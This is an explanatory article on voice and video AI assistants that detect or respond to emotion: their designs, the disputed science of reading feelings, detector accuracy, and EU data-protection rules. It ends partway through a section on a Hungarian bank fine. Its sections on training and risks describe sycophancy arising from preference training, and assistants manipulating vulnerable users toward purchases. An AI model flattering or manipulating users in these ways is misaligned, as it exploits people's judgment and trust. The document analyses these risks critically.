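# Regulation of voice and video AI assistants that detect and respond to emotion

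## How voice and video assistants detect and express emotion

An emotionally responsive assistant is a conversational AI system that adjusts its words or tone to cues about a user's mood. These cues can come from what the user says, how they say it or, if a camera is on, their face. Such assistants now run on ordinary smartphones, answer calls for restaurants, tutor language students and serve as companions. Critics worry that they will manipulate people, make them emotionally dependent, or win more trust than they deserve. The European Union, China and some US states have rules relevant to these concerns. Whether a rule applies to an assistant often depends on technical details such as what the system takes in, what it infers, and what it keeps.

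These products draw on affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab defined in a 1997 book of that name. *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) describes early systems that used fixed rules and simple machine learning to sort faces and voices into a handful of basic emotions. These systems only classified emotions. An assistant in 2026 is usually a general-purpose AI model with a voice, and anything it does with emotion happens during a conversation.

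### One exchange, two designs

A user might sigh and tell a voice assistant, in a slow, flat voice, "Yeah, the interview went great." The words are positive, but the prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech) suggests that the interview went badly.

In the older design, three models handle this remark in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribes the recording, a large language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way. Its announcement of newer voice models, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), concedes that the chain could lose information between models and that its responses were slow and stilted. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, explains that only text passes from one stage to the next, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. In the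 example, the language model receives five words and no sigh, so it will probably offer congratulations. The text-to-speech model, in turn, has little besides the written reply to guide its tone. A chained assistant can still respond to a mood that the user puts into words, such as "I've been crying all day", because the words appear in the transcript.

A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces sound directly. Researchers showed in 2021 that a language model can work on small units of sound much as it works on pieces of text, and later systems handled both sound and text in one model. In such a model, the sigh and the flat pitch reach the network that composes the answer, which sets its words and delivery together. The assistant might lower its voice and reply that the user doesn't sound so sure.

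OpenAI made this change with Advanced Voice Mode, the voice mode of its 2024 model GPT-4o, but that mode still waited for a silence before it answered. GPT-Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning that it takes in and produces sound at the same time. *One model talks, another one thinks* compares GPT-Live to a telephone call and the older mode to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or make a small noise such as "mhmm". This makes timing a means of expression. People show attention with a well-placed "mhmm", and a user may well interpret the model's "mhmm" the same way.

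Real products mix the two designs. GPT-Live passes hard questions to a separate model in the background. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for outside developers in which that separate model can be one that works on text. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which one model processes the user's speech, including its tone, and another produces the spoken reply. Its developers trained the first model partly on datasets recorded for speech emotion recognition.

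Nor does a model that receives prosody necessarily make use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in two speech models the acoustic information was present but largely unused. Erasing that information from one of them, Ultravox, cost it only 3.1% on a task with natural speech. The cost was 15.7% on a task with computer-generated speech, though artefacts of the synthesis may have inflated that figure. The remedy it proposes is to train models directly on tasks where the right answer depends on how someone speaks. Without such training, an assistant that appears to respond to a user's tone may be working mostly from the words. (How accurately any system can read a mood is a separate and long-running dispute.)

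### Cameras and avatars

A camera adds facial expressions to the cues an assistant receives. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers building on its Gemini models, an application sends video as individual images, at most one per second. A brief expression such as a wince may therefore fall between two frames, while a smile that lasts five seconds will show up.

According to Fabiano, purpose-built software for reading faces instead uses a neural network that passes filters across an image, picks out edges and textures, and combines these into larger patterns that it associates with particular expressions; further networks can follow how an expression changes over time. A system that uses both face and voice can merge the two streams before analysing them, or analyse each separately and average the results.

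An assistant's newest voice mode does not always support video. OpenAI launched GPT-Live without video, and in late September 2026 ChatGPT's video and screen sharing still ran on the older Advanced mode, according to The News International's *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026).

An assistant with an avatar (an animated face or figure that moves with its speech) can express emotion by smiling and nodding as well as through its tone of voice. *Feeling Machines*, a position paper by Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), argues that users trust a system more, stay longer and disclose more when it mirrors their tone or smiles at the right moment. Its example is Zara the Supergirl, a prototype virtual android whose early users were more willing to share personal thoughts when it matched their mood. Early evaluations of one prototype are weak evidence for such a general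 claim. The effect can also reverse, because a nearly human face that moves slightly late or stiffly tends to unsettle people, a reaction that roboticists call the uncanny valley.

### Reacting, labelling and storing

When a user comes home from an interview and says "great" in a flat voice, an assistant can use that remark in several ways, and the law treats those uses differently.

A voice assistant can respond to a user's emotion without naming it, for example by speaking more softly or slowly. Google offers a setting called "affective dialog" that developers can turn on to change how Gemini's spoken replies sound. According to Google's guide, the setting lets Gemini "adapt its response style to the input expression and tone".

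An assistant can label emotion, which means producing an explicit statement about the user's emotional state that a person or another program can read. The label can be a word such as "sad", a position on scales of pleasantness and energy, or a set of probabilities spread over several emotions. The clearest commercial case was the Empathic Voice Interface from the company Hume, which returned a transcript with measures of vocal expression attached to each sentence. According to Hume's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the interface also responded to frustration with an apologetic tone and to sadness with sympathy. Hume set 13 November 2026 as the end of access to that service, but it has also marketed a tool that it describes as turning vocal, facial and language expression into structured scores.

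The assistant can also store the label in a profile of the user. Fabiano describes a process in which software extracts features from a voice or face, classifies them, and then interprets the result using the person's profile and past interactions. For the imaginary user, the entry might read "low mood after interviews, third time this month". The assistant could use it to ask a kind question next week, or it could help to time an advertisement. Fabiano distinguishes explicit emotional data, which people report about themselves, from implicit data, which a system derives from their behaviour. He also warns that consumer products may gather emotional data without users' full awareness.

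It is hard to separate reacting to emotion from labelling it. For an earlier Gemini model, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes affective dialog as the ability to "understand and respond appropriately to users' emotional expressions". That wording suggests a system that identifies emotions, while the other guide suggests one that only adjusts its style. Examining a model's inner workings does not resolve the question either, because a model trained on emotion-recognition recordings may represent something very like a label internally without outputting it. Even if a company stores only the sound files, it can run a labelling tool on them later.

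### How training can reward warmth and agreement

Developers commonly refine a model using human preferences. People compare two replies to the same remark and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they picked. Developers often train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions in place of human ones.

Many people choose the kinder of two equally accurate replies, and some prefer a reply that endorses their opinion to one that correctly challenges it. Over many thousands of comparisons, these small preferences make the model warmer and more agreeable than anyone specifically asked for. Researchers call the excessive agreement sycophancy. Chavan and colleagues make the related point that people engage with what they already believe, so systems that companies train for engagement repeat those beliefs back to them.

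When an assistant speaks, raters respond to a pleasant delivery as well as to pleasant words, so this process can shape both. Hume advertised its voice interface as "optimized for user satisfaction" through reinforcement learning, the family of methods just described. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with the older mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, partly for pleasantness, and reports that they strongly preferred the new models. That evaluation may have played no part in training, but a company that uses such ratings to decide what to release also favours assistants that sound pleasant.

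A frightened caller is better off with a gentle voice than a brusque one, but a ten-minute conversation cannot show how months of daily conversation affect someone. OpenAI already tests for emotional reliance before release and has said that it will monitor it over the longer term. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the larger new model scored 0.82 for safe handling of emotional reliance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, on prompts that the company chose for their difficulty. The drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a more natural voice does not automatically make a model better at handling emotional reliance.

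### Products in use in late 2026

General-purpose voice assistants reach the most people. OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes dictation, which may not involve a spoken reply. Google gave Gemini Live a more expressive speech model on Android and iOS in November 2025 (Android Authority, 2025, *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human*). By July 2026, Google was testing controls for the assistant's warmth, energy, formality and speed, according to Pal (2026, *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*). Voice is also moving into office work. Anthropic connected Claude's voice mode to larger models and to tools such as Notion (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful*), and Google added voice features to Gmail, Docs and Keep for paying customers (Moon, 2026, *Google rolls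 out AI-powered voice capabilities for Gmail, Docs and Keep*).

Companion apps sell the relationship itself. Chavan and colleagues name Replika, Candy AI and DreamGF, whose characters act as friends, mentors or romantic partners.

A business that deploys a call-centre or telephone agent decides how the agent should sound. Since September 2026, developers have been able to rent GPT-Live-1 for five cents a minute and set its tone, pace and style with written instructions. Yelp, an early customer, uses it in Yelp Host, which answers calls to restaurants about reservations and food orders. Yelp's technology chief told OpenAI that callers had begun to speak in fuller, more natural sentences.

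Some toys and wearables, such as plush animals, pendants and glasses, use similar models, and their microphones may pick up a child or a passer-by who never opened an app. Home devices may follow. According to a leak described in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026), OpenAI plans to release a movable speaker without a screen, possibly with cameras, as a home companion in 2027.

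These categories overlap. The same GPT-Live-1 model can take a dinner booking or keep a lonely person company, and users can confide in a general assistant. This makes it harder to apply any law that defines the products it covers by their purpose.

### Manipulation, emotional dependence and misplaced trust

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. An assistant informs a user when it explains what the premium plan costs and includes, but it manipulates them if it waits until they sound tired and upset, then says in a wounded voice that they could talk for longer on the premium plan. Chavan and colleagues note that a system that mirrors feelings may also exploit a user's vulnerability inadvertently, and preference training is one way this could happen.

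Users are emotionally dependent on an assistant when they feel they need it and are distressed when separated from it. Frequent use alone is not dependence. A dependent user might talk to a companion every evening, start turning down invitations to avoid missing the conversation, and feel panicky when the service goes down for a night. When the company behind Replika altered or removed some of its features, including erotic role-play, users reported feeling grief and betrayal, as though they had lost a person.

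Misplaced trust means relying on an assistant more than its accuracy, loyalty or qualifications justify. For example, a man might ask whether he can take two medicines together, hear a calm, kind voice say yes, and not ring the pharmacist. A human professional's calm might be some evidence that the answer is right, because people often falter when they are unsure, but a synthetic voice can sound just as calm when the answer is wrong. Loyalty is easier to overlook. The same man may assume that such a sympathetic listener is on his side, even though a business wrote its instructions. Telling people that they are talking to a machine only partly helps, because, as Chavan and colleagues observe, even fully aware users can form deep attachments.

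## The disputed science of reading emotion, and the first limits on its use, to 2023

A detector can pick out sad users only if sadness leaves a fairly regular trace in the face or voice. Many people assume that emotions do leave such traces, and expect a happy person to smile and an angry one to scowl. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this assumption the "common view" and argue against it at length. According to the Association for Psychological Science, which published their review, the five authors examined more than 1,000 published findings. They focused on the face and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

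The common view simplifies the "basic emotion" approach, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential. In that approach, each emotion has a typical facial configuration, such as furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips for anger, and people's actual expressions vary around it. Companies built products on the idea. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's website, which described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

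Few scientists claim that facial movements or vocal cues match emotional experiences one to one. Even Dacher Keltner, who defends the value of expressions as evidence of emotion, wrote with a colleague in 2017 that they do not. Scientists disagree about how closely expressions track emotions, and whether a machine can do anything useful with the link.

### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

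Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They cite a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Most of the expected faces appeared more often than chance would predict, so the link is real, but software that looked for scowls would miss most angry people.

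Specificity is whether a facial expression appears with one emotion and not with other states. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Even when they are not happy, they can produce the smile that crinkles the corners of the eyes, long thought to be a sign of genuine happiness. The evidence on specificity is thin because most studies never reported how often the expected expression appeared without the emotion.

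Generalisability is whether reliability and specificity hold up across studies, situations and populations. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes an experiment in which Hadza people in Tanzania labelled six standard posed faces in their own words. About 65% called the scowl angry, well above chance, but some used the same word for a wrinkled nose. For four of the six faces, participants gave the expected label no more often than chance. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently saw the wide-eyed gasp, which is supposed to express fear, as a threat. Barrett and colleagues add that people in several small-scale societies could still tell pleasant from unpleasant expressions. A machine may likewise detect that someone is upset more easily than it can distinguish sadness from anger.

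The way researchers ask people to identify emotions also affects the answers. Participants agree much more when they choose from a short list of emotion words than when they supply their own. Given other options, they will call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Most emotion detectors are also limited to a short list of labels.

Nobody has an independent measure of what a person feels. When someone is angry, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore compare faces with people's own reports or with observers' opinions, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those reports or opinions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial emotion readers detect facial movements, but that inferring emotion from those movements lacks scientific support.

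*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

### The defenders' reply

Basic-emotion theorists explain the variation by saying that people hide what they feel, follow local rules about what it is polite to show, and have something like regional accents in their expressions. For example, a waiter who smiles at a rude customer can still be angry. Barrett and colleagues answer that the variation is too large for this explanation. Even if the theorists are right, their explanation is little help to a video assistant, whose camera can detect the waiter's smile but not the anger it hides.

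*Mapping the Passions*, a paper by Alan Cowen, Keltner and two others in the same issue of the journal, objects on different grounds, arguing that six emotions were the wrong thing to test. On this account, people distinguish dozens of varieties of emotion in the face, body and voice, including embarrassment, triumph and sympathy, and these blend into one another. If so, the failure of six stereotyped faces would reveal little about expression in general, and large datasets and machine learning might find the patterns that earlier experiments missed.

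In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and so on, and asked the viewers what they had felt. Facial expressions averaged across many viewers were a good predictor of the average feeling reported, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan (1 would be perfect). With a single viewer's face, the correlation fell to 0.26 and 0.14.

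An assistant usually sees only one face, so the lower, single-face figures are the relevant ones. Even those came from favourable conditions, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively after some people in pilot versions had held back. The single-face figures also measure how well one person's face predicted what viewers felt on average, not what that person felt. Averaging over many faces might suit a film studio testing a trailer. An assistant might compensate for having only one face by learning that user's habits over months of conversation, but this experiment did not test that. Cowen works at Hume, the voice-interface company, and so has a commercial interest in the outcome.

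The defenders have more support on culture. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had closely similar meanings across the cultures it compared. Critics suspect that some of this variety comes from the method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* points out that Cowen and Keltner began with 34 emotion categories, searched for videos to match them, and then asked viewers to choose among the same 34. Barrett and others have argued that the statistical technique Cowen and Keltner applied to the answers tends to recover the categories the researchers put in.

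A third position is that facial expressions are mainly for communicating with other people. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* suggests that an "angry" face often conveys condemnation and a "sad" one disappointment, whatever the person feels. If so, a detector could identify the social signal correctly and still be wrong about the person's mood.

### How developers train and score detectors

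Developers train a detector on recordings labeled with emotions, then test it on recordings that weren't used in training. The labels come from one of two sources.

In acted speech, a performer says a line in an assigned emotion, which becomes the recording's label. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) recommends one such collection, RAVDESS, for work that needs clean, controlled recordings. The label is certain only as a record of what the performer meant to convey. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, note that psychologists have traditionally used posed faces too. They argue that researchers, by treating expressions as direct readouts of emotion, have confused how people respond to an expression's appearance with how accurately they read the feeling behind it. Likewise, a detector's high score on acted voices is evidence only that it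 recognises performed emotion.

For recordings of natural speech, listeners label the emotions afterwards. The best-known collection in English, MSP-Podcast, contains clips from publicly available podcasts. One release has 151,654 clips from more than 1,500 speakers. Listeners choose a main emotion for each clip and rate how pleasant, active and dominant the speaker sounds on seven-point scales. The majority choice becomes the label. If three listeners hear sadness in a clip and two hear no particular emotion, the clip is labelled "sad", and a detector that outputs "neutral" is scored as wrong.

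*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), an entry in a contest at the Interspeech conference, explains that at least five people labelled each clip and that the organisers left clips without an agreed emotion out of the test. The test therefore excluded the most ambiguous speech, which an assistant cannot avoid. *MATER* (2025), another entry, describes a test set of 3,200 clips divided evenly among eight emotions. Contempt and fear are far rarer than neutral speech in ordinary conversation, so an even split can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

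Some researchers keep listeners' disagreement in the data instead of using only the majority answer. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) trains a model to predict the spread of listeners' answers, so the clip above would be labeled 60% sad and 40% neutral. This reflects the answers more accurately than a single label does, but it still records what listeners heard rather than what the speaker felt.

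Labellers' judgments also shift with the faces they have seen. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted faces into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw more scowls came to require a stronger scowl before calling a face upset. A company's labels may therefore depend partly on the mix of clips its labellers saw.

Cultural differences can make emotion detectors less accurate for particular groups. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, or the reverse, its predictions got worse, mainly because the Japanese participants moved their faces less for similar reported feelings. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity of expression recovered most of the lost accuracy, though only 61 Japanese people took part in the survey. A detector without that adjustment would tend to underestimate the feelings of Japanese users.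 It could do the same to anyone whose face or voice is less animated than those in the training data.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*VoxEmo* (2026) tests two models that take in speech, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 emotion datasets and scores them by macro-F1. For each emotion, F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages these scores, counting rare emotions as much as common ones. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing among eight equally common emotions scores about 12.5.

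After further training on each dataset, Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on speech recorded "in the wild". Its scores stayed below 40 on ten of the 36 test sets. One of these was MSP-Podcast, which has 213,000 clips, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the low scores.

The extra training raised Qwen2-Audio's score by an average of 23.7 points over its best result from written prompts alone. A general-purpose voice model without such training may therefore be much worse at naming emotions than one would expect from its fluent, sympathetic replies. Giving the models both a transcript and a written description of the sound did not seem to help on any dataset.

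Qwen2-Audio did improve on older specialised systems, which had scored below 34 on two sets of natural dialogue, MELD and M3ED. It beat them by 6.3 points on MELD and 4.4 on M3ED. It is also a fairly small open model, and the newest commercial voice models may do better. The gap between acted and natural speech is the more durable finding, because it appears within a single model scored by a single method.

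Software that identifies movements of individual facial muscles is also less accurate on everyday images. It agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures, according to Barrett and colleagues, but in a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer vision models have probably narrowed that difference, but they still have to infer the feeling from the movement.

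### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose that a company wants its voice assistant to notice distressed users. Its detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, which would be a good result by the standards above. Suppose also that 2% of users are distressed at any one time. Among 1,000 users, the detector produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
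| Distressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not distressed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are correct, or about 14%. In proportions, this is (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 0.14. This happens even when the detector works as expected, because undistressed users outnumber distressed ones 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the undistressed produces most of the alarms.

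Barrett and colleagues call inferring an emotional state from an outward sign "reverse inference". In this example, 80% of distressed people sound distressed, but only 14% of the people who sound distressed are in distress. If a company advertises only the first figure, its customers have to guess the second.

Catching more distressed users would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector found all 20, that share would be about 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 62%. The setting matters as much as the software. On a crisis line where 20% of callers are distressed, about two-thirds of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

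Repeated use makes a false alarm more likely. If errors were independent from day to day, a user who was never distressed but talked to the assistant daily would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in a week. In practice, the errors would cluster among certain users. Someone with a naturally flat voice might set off the alarm repeatedly, while others never would.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the assistant does next. If it softens its voice or asks whether the user is all right, 98 mistakes do little harm, and 16 people may be glad to be asked. If it calls a relative, or adds "unstable" to a profile that an insurer can buy, the same error rate is hard to defend. The same problem arises with any legal duty to detect distress, such as the one in China's later rules.

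### From doubt to restraint, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded that year with a joint opinion. The two bodies advocated a ban on emotion recognition, according to *How do you solve a problem like Alexa?* (Atabey, Schafer and Urquhart, 2023). Kolman (2025), in *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, attributes such criticism, which the UN's human rights chief shared, mainly to the technology's disputed scientific basis and its intrusiveness.

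In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service, which outside developers could build into their own products, would stop inferring emotional states, along with attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access at once and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft gave reasons similar to those of the 2019 review: experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, and the link between facial expression and emotion does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or deny them services.

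Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft kept the capability for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, a response by researchers who study emotional AI, noted that the retirement applied only to the Azure Face service. For other systems that infer emotion, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment.

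In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told organisations to assess the risks to the public before using emotion analysis, and said it would investigate those that behaved irresponsibly. In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said of these products, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He said he had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. In BBC News' *UK watchdog warns of emotion-analysis tech risks*, he compared the worst of them to the plastic fortune-telling fish found in Christmas crackers. The warning covered speech and body movements as well as faces. It introduced no new ban, and it left room for products that were accountable and "backed by science".

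That condition would not satisfy everyone who wanted a ban. Better detectors would address the objection that the technology does not work, but they would make the objection about intrusion more serious, because a company that can reliably tell when someone is lonely can more easily sell to that person.

Atabey and colleagues applied this worry to a voice assistant while the AI Act was still a draft. They discuss an Amazon patent for inferring states such as stress, boredom and fear from the pitch and other qualities of a voice, partly to choose "highly relevant and timely" audio, including advertisements. The patent is evidence that Amazon considered such a system, but not that it sells one. They imagine Alexa overhearing a family quarrel and playing each person soothing music. The same system could also play cheerful music to make someone more optimistic just before a purchase.

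The draft handled such a system awkwardly. It treated emotion recognition as high-risk when police or border agencies used it, but imposed only light transparency duties on its use in games. Its ban on manipulation applied only if physical or psychological harm followed, so money lost through an impulsive purchase might not count. Atabey and colleagues argue that Alexa's mood-based music could be classed as prohibited, high-risk or low-risk, depending on how one describes it. The final Act banned emotion inference only at work and in education, which went further than the draft but fell well short of the regulators' proposal.

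## Data protection law applied to voices, faces and inferred moods, 2018 to 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted emotion recognition before the AI Act was proposed. Since May 2018, it has applied to any information about an identified or identifiable person, including opinions and guesses. If a company adds "low mood" to a user's profile, the label is personal data even if the software got it wrong. The company needs a legal reason to create the label, must tell the user about it, and may not collect more data than its purpose requires.

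The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as information about health or religion. A record of a person's moods does not automatically qualify.

### Recording, identifying and inferring

Suppose again that a user comes home from an interview and says "great" in a flat voice. The assistant's recording of the remark is personal data because the company can link it to an account.

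Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. A voiceprint fits this definition because it is a mathematical model of a voice that software can compare with later speech to identify the speaker. An ordinary recording becomes biometric data only when someone processes it in a similar way.

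Article 9, which prohibits the use of special category data unless an exemption applies, is narrower still. It covers biometric data only when a company uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". An assistant falls under Article 9 if it compares the flat "great" with stored voiceprints to find out which family member is speaking. Analysing the same sound to find out whether the speaker is disappointed is not covered, at least on biometric grounds, even if the company knows who the user is from their account, because it did not use the voice to identify them.

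The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) are not entirely consistent about whether voice data is always biometric. They call it "inherently biometric", but a footnote applies the GDPR's rule for photographs, which are biometric only when processed with technology that allows unique identification. The footnote is closer to the wording of the GDPR's definition of biometric data in Article 4(14). On either view, Article 9 applies only if the company uses the voice to identify someone or the data is sensitive for another reason.

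The same reasoning works for video. Software that measures the corners of a user's mouth and eyes may produce data detailed enough to identify the user, which would make it biometric. If the company uses those measurements only to detect a smile, they still fall outside Article 9. (The AI Act later adopted a wider definition of biometric data, without the requirement of unique identification.)

| What the company does | Biometric data? | Special category data? |
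|---|---|---|
| Stores a recording of a request | Probably not | Only if it reveals something on the Article 9 list |
| Matches a voice to a stored voiceprint | Yes | Yes |
| Measures a face to detect a smile | If the measurements could identify the person | Not if it identifies nobody with them |
| Labels a user "annoyed" | No | No |
| Labels a user "probably depressed" | No | Yes, as health data |

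### When a mood counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR lists health data but not mood. The regulation defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. An inference that someone is "probably depressed" clearly reveals such information, while an inference that they are "annoyed about a late delivery" does not.

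The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that inferred information of this kind gets the same protection as information stated outright. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the buyer might have ordered them for someone else. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that Article 9 can apply whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company intended to collect it. A company therefore could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that its depression detector is unreliable.

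None of these cases involved a mood, and the moods that are hardest to classify as health data lie between annoyance and depression. One entry that reads "low mood after interviews" is probably not health data. Months of such entries begin to resemble a record of symptoms, particularly in an app that promises to relieve anxiety. Regulators have not gone so far as to treat anything from which a doctor might deduce an illness as health data. That rule would cover nearly every voice recording, because voices carry coughs, slurred words and tiredness. A workable test might be whether the company draws a conclusion about health or keeps records that make one easy to draw.

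An assistant does not need to analyse a user's voice to infer depression. Confortini's *Emotions Recognition Systems and Data Economy* cites research in which people with depression seemed to use more first-person singular words such as "I" and "me". A text chatbot could look for that pattern without any biometric data, and a resulting label of "depressed" would be as sensitive as one inferred from a voice.

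A company can process ordinary personal data because a contract requires it or because its own legitimate interests outweigh the user's, but neither reason is enough for special category data. To process that data, a consumer app would usually need explicit consent, which means a clear statement of agreement to that particular use.

### Choosing a legal basis

The maker of an assistant must comply with a separate law, the e-Privacy Directive, before analysing a voice. The directive requires companies to get consent before storing or reading information on someone's phone or smart speaker, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. That exception covers sending a spoken command to a server, but not building a profile of the speaker.

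The company then needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, of which the most relevant here are a contract with the user, consent, and legitimate interests. The EDPB accepts that a contract can cover recording a request, interpreting it and replying. A contract can also cover personalisation if this is really part of the service, which depends on how the company promotes the product, what an average user expects, and whether the product could work without it. The maker of a companion app advertised as able to hear how people feel has a fair argument that softening the app's voice is part of what users signed up for. The argument is much weaker for a kitchen speaker that sets timers. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because some people use them as a search engine and others as a confidant.

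In the EDPB's view, advertising always requires consent because users never request it as a service. The assistant's maker would therefore need the user's consent before using the flat "great" to time an advert. The maker also cannot normally rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training better models on people's recordings, because the assistant already works without that training.

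A company that relies on consent should offer a separate choice for each purpose, so that a user can agree to voice identification but refuse to let staff listen to recordings. It must be able to prove that the user agreed. For children under 16, a parent has to give or authorise consent, although EU countries may lower that age to 13. Users can withdraw consent, and the company must then stop training on their data, but the EDPB does not require it to delete a model it has already trained.

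### The 2021 guidelines on mood

In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB observed that companies had patented ways to infer health and emotional states from a voice, and it described sentiment analysis as far beyond what users would reasonably expect. It added that a recording contains clues to a speaker's stress, but users cannot tell whether anyone analyses them. It therefore said that companies should state which aspects of a voice they process.

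The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) most restrictive advice concerns data minimisation, which means using only the data a company needs. For example, it advised companies to "not perform any analysis on the user's voice" to learn about mental state or possible disease. Read literally, this would rule out almost every emotionally responsive assistant, but the guidelines are advice on how to interpret the law, and what data a company needs depends on the service it provides.

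The advice also assumes the older, chained design, which can discard a speaker's tone and still carry out a request such as playing a song. A speech-to-speech model has no separate step for analysing tone that the company could leave out. The advice applies most clearly to a company that produces or stores a label such as "stressed". It is much less clear whether a model that only answers more softly has derived information about someone's mental state.

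According to the EDPB, the right to correct inaccurate data extends to inferences, so a user who finds "low mood" in their profile could dispute it. Since nobody has an independent measure of feeling, the user's own account would often be the best evidence. Companies must also give people a copy of their data on request, and the EDPB doubts that a list of past conversations is enough, because it usually omits much of what the company holds.

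The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company has to describe what it plans to do, assess the risks and decide how to reduce them. The EDPB considers it "very likely" that voice assistants need such an assessment. A feature that detects or responds to emotion would strengthen the case, especially if children or people in distress will use it.

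### People who never chose the assistant

A microphone also records people who have not opened an account, such as a partner in the next room or a friend who calls during a conversation. The EDPB distinguishes registered users, people who knowingly talk to someone else's assistant, and people who set one off by accident. All three groups have rights under the GDPR, and the company should inform them all, which the EDPB admits could be especially difficult. Waking an assistant by mistake does not count as consent. If the company finds a recording made this way during a review, it should delete it at once.

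Emotional features make compliance harder when several people share an assistant. Suppose one member of a household agrees to mood analysis and the others do not. To analyse only the person who agreed, the assistant has to know who is speaking, and the obvious method is to compare each voice with a voiceprint. That comparison uses biometric data to identify people, so Article 9 of the GDPR applies to everyone in the room. The company would be subjecting the others to a more tightly regulated form of processing in order to respect their refusal of mood analysis.

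To limit the problem, the EDPB suggests that assistants turn on voice identification only when a user asks for it, keep voiceprints on the device instead of a remote server, and filter out background voices. A company could also limit mood analysis to a personal device with headphones, which would exclude most bystanders' voices, though a camera could still record their faces.

### Hungary's fine for analysing callers' emotions

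The clearest European case on emotion in voices involved Budapest Bank, which recorded its customer service phone calls and used software to analyse the new recordings every night. The software estimated each caller's emotional state from measurements that included the speed, volume and tone of speech, silences and certain keywords, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

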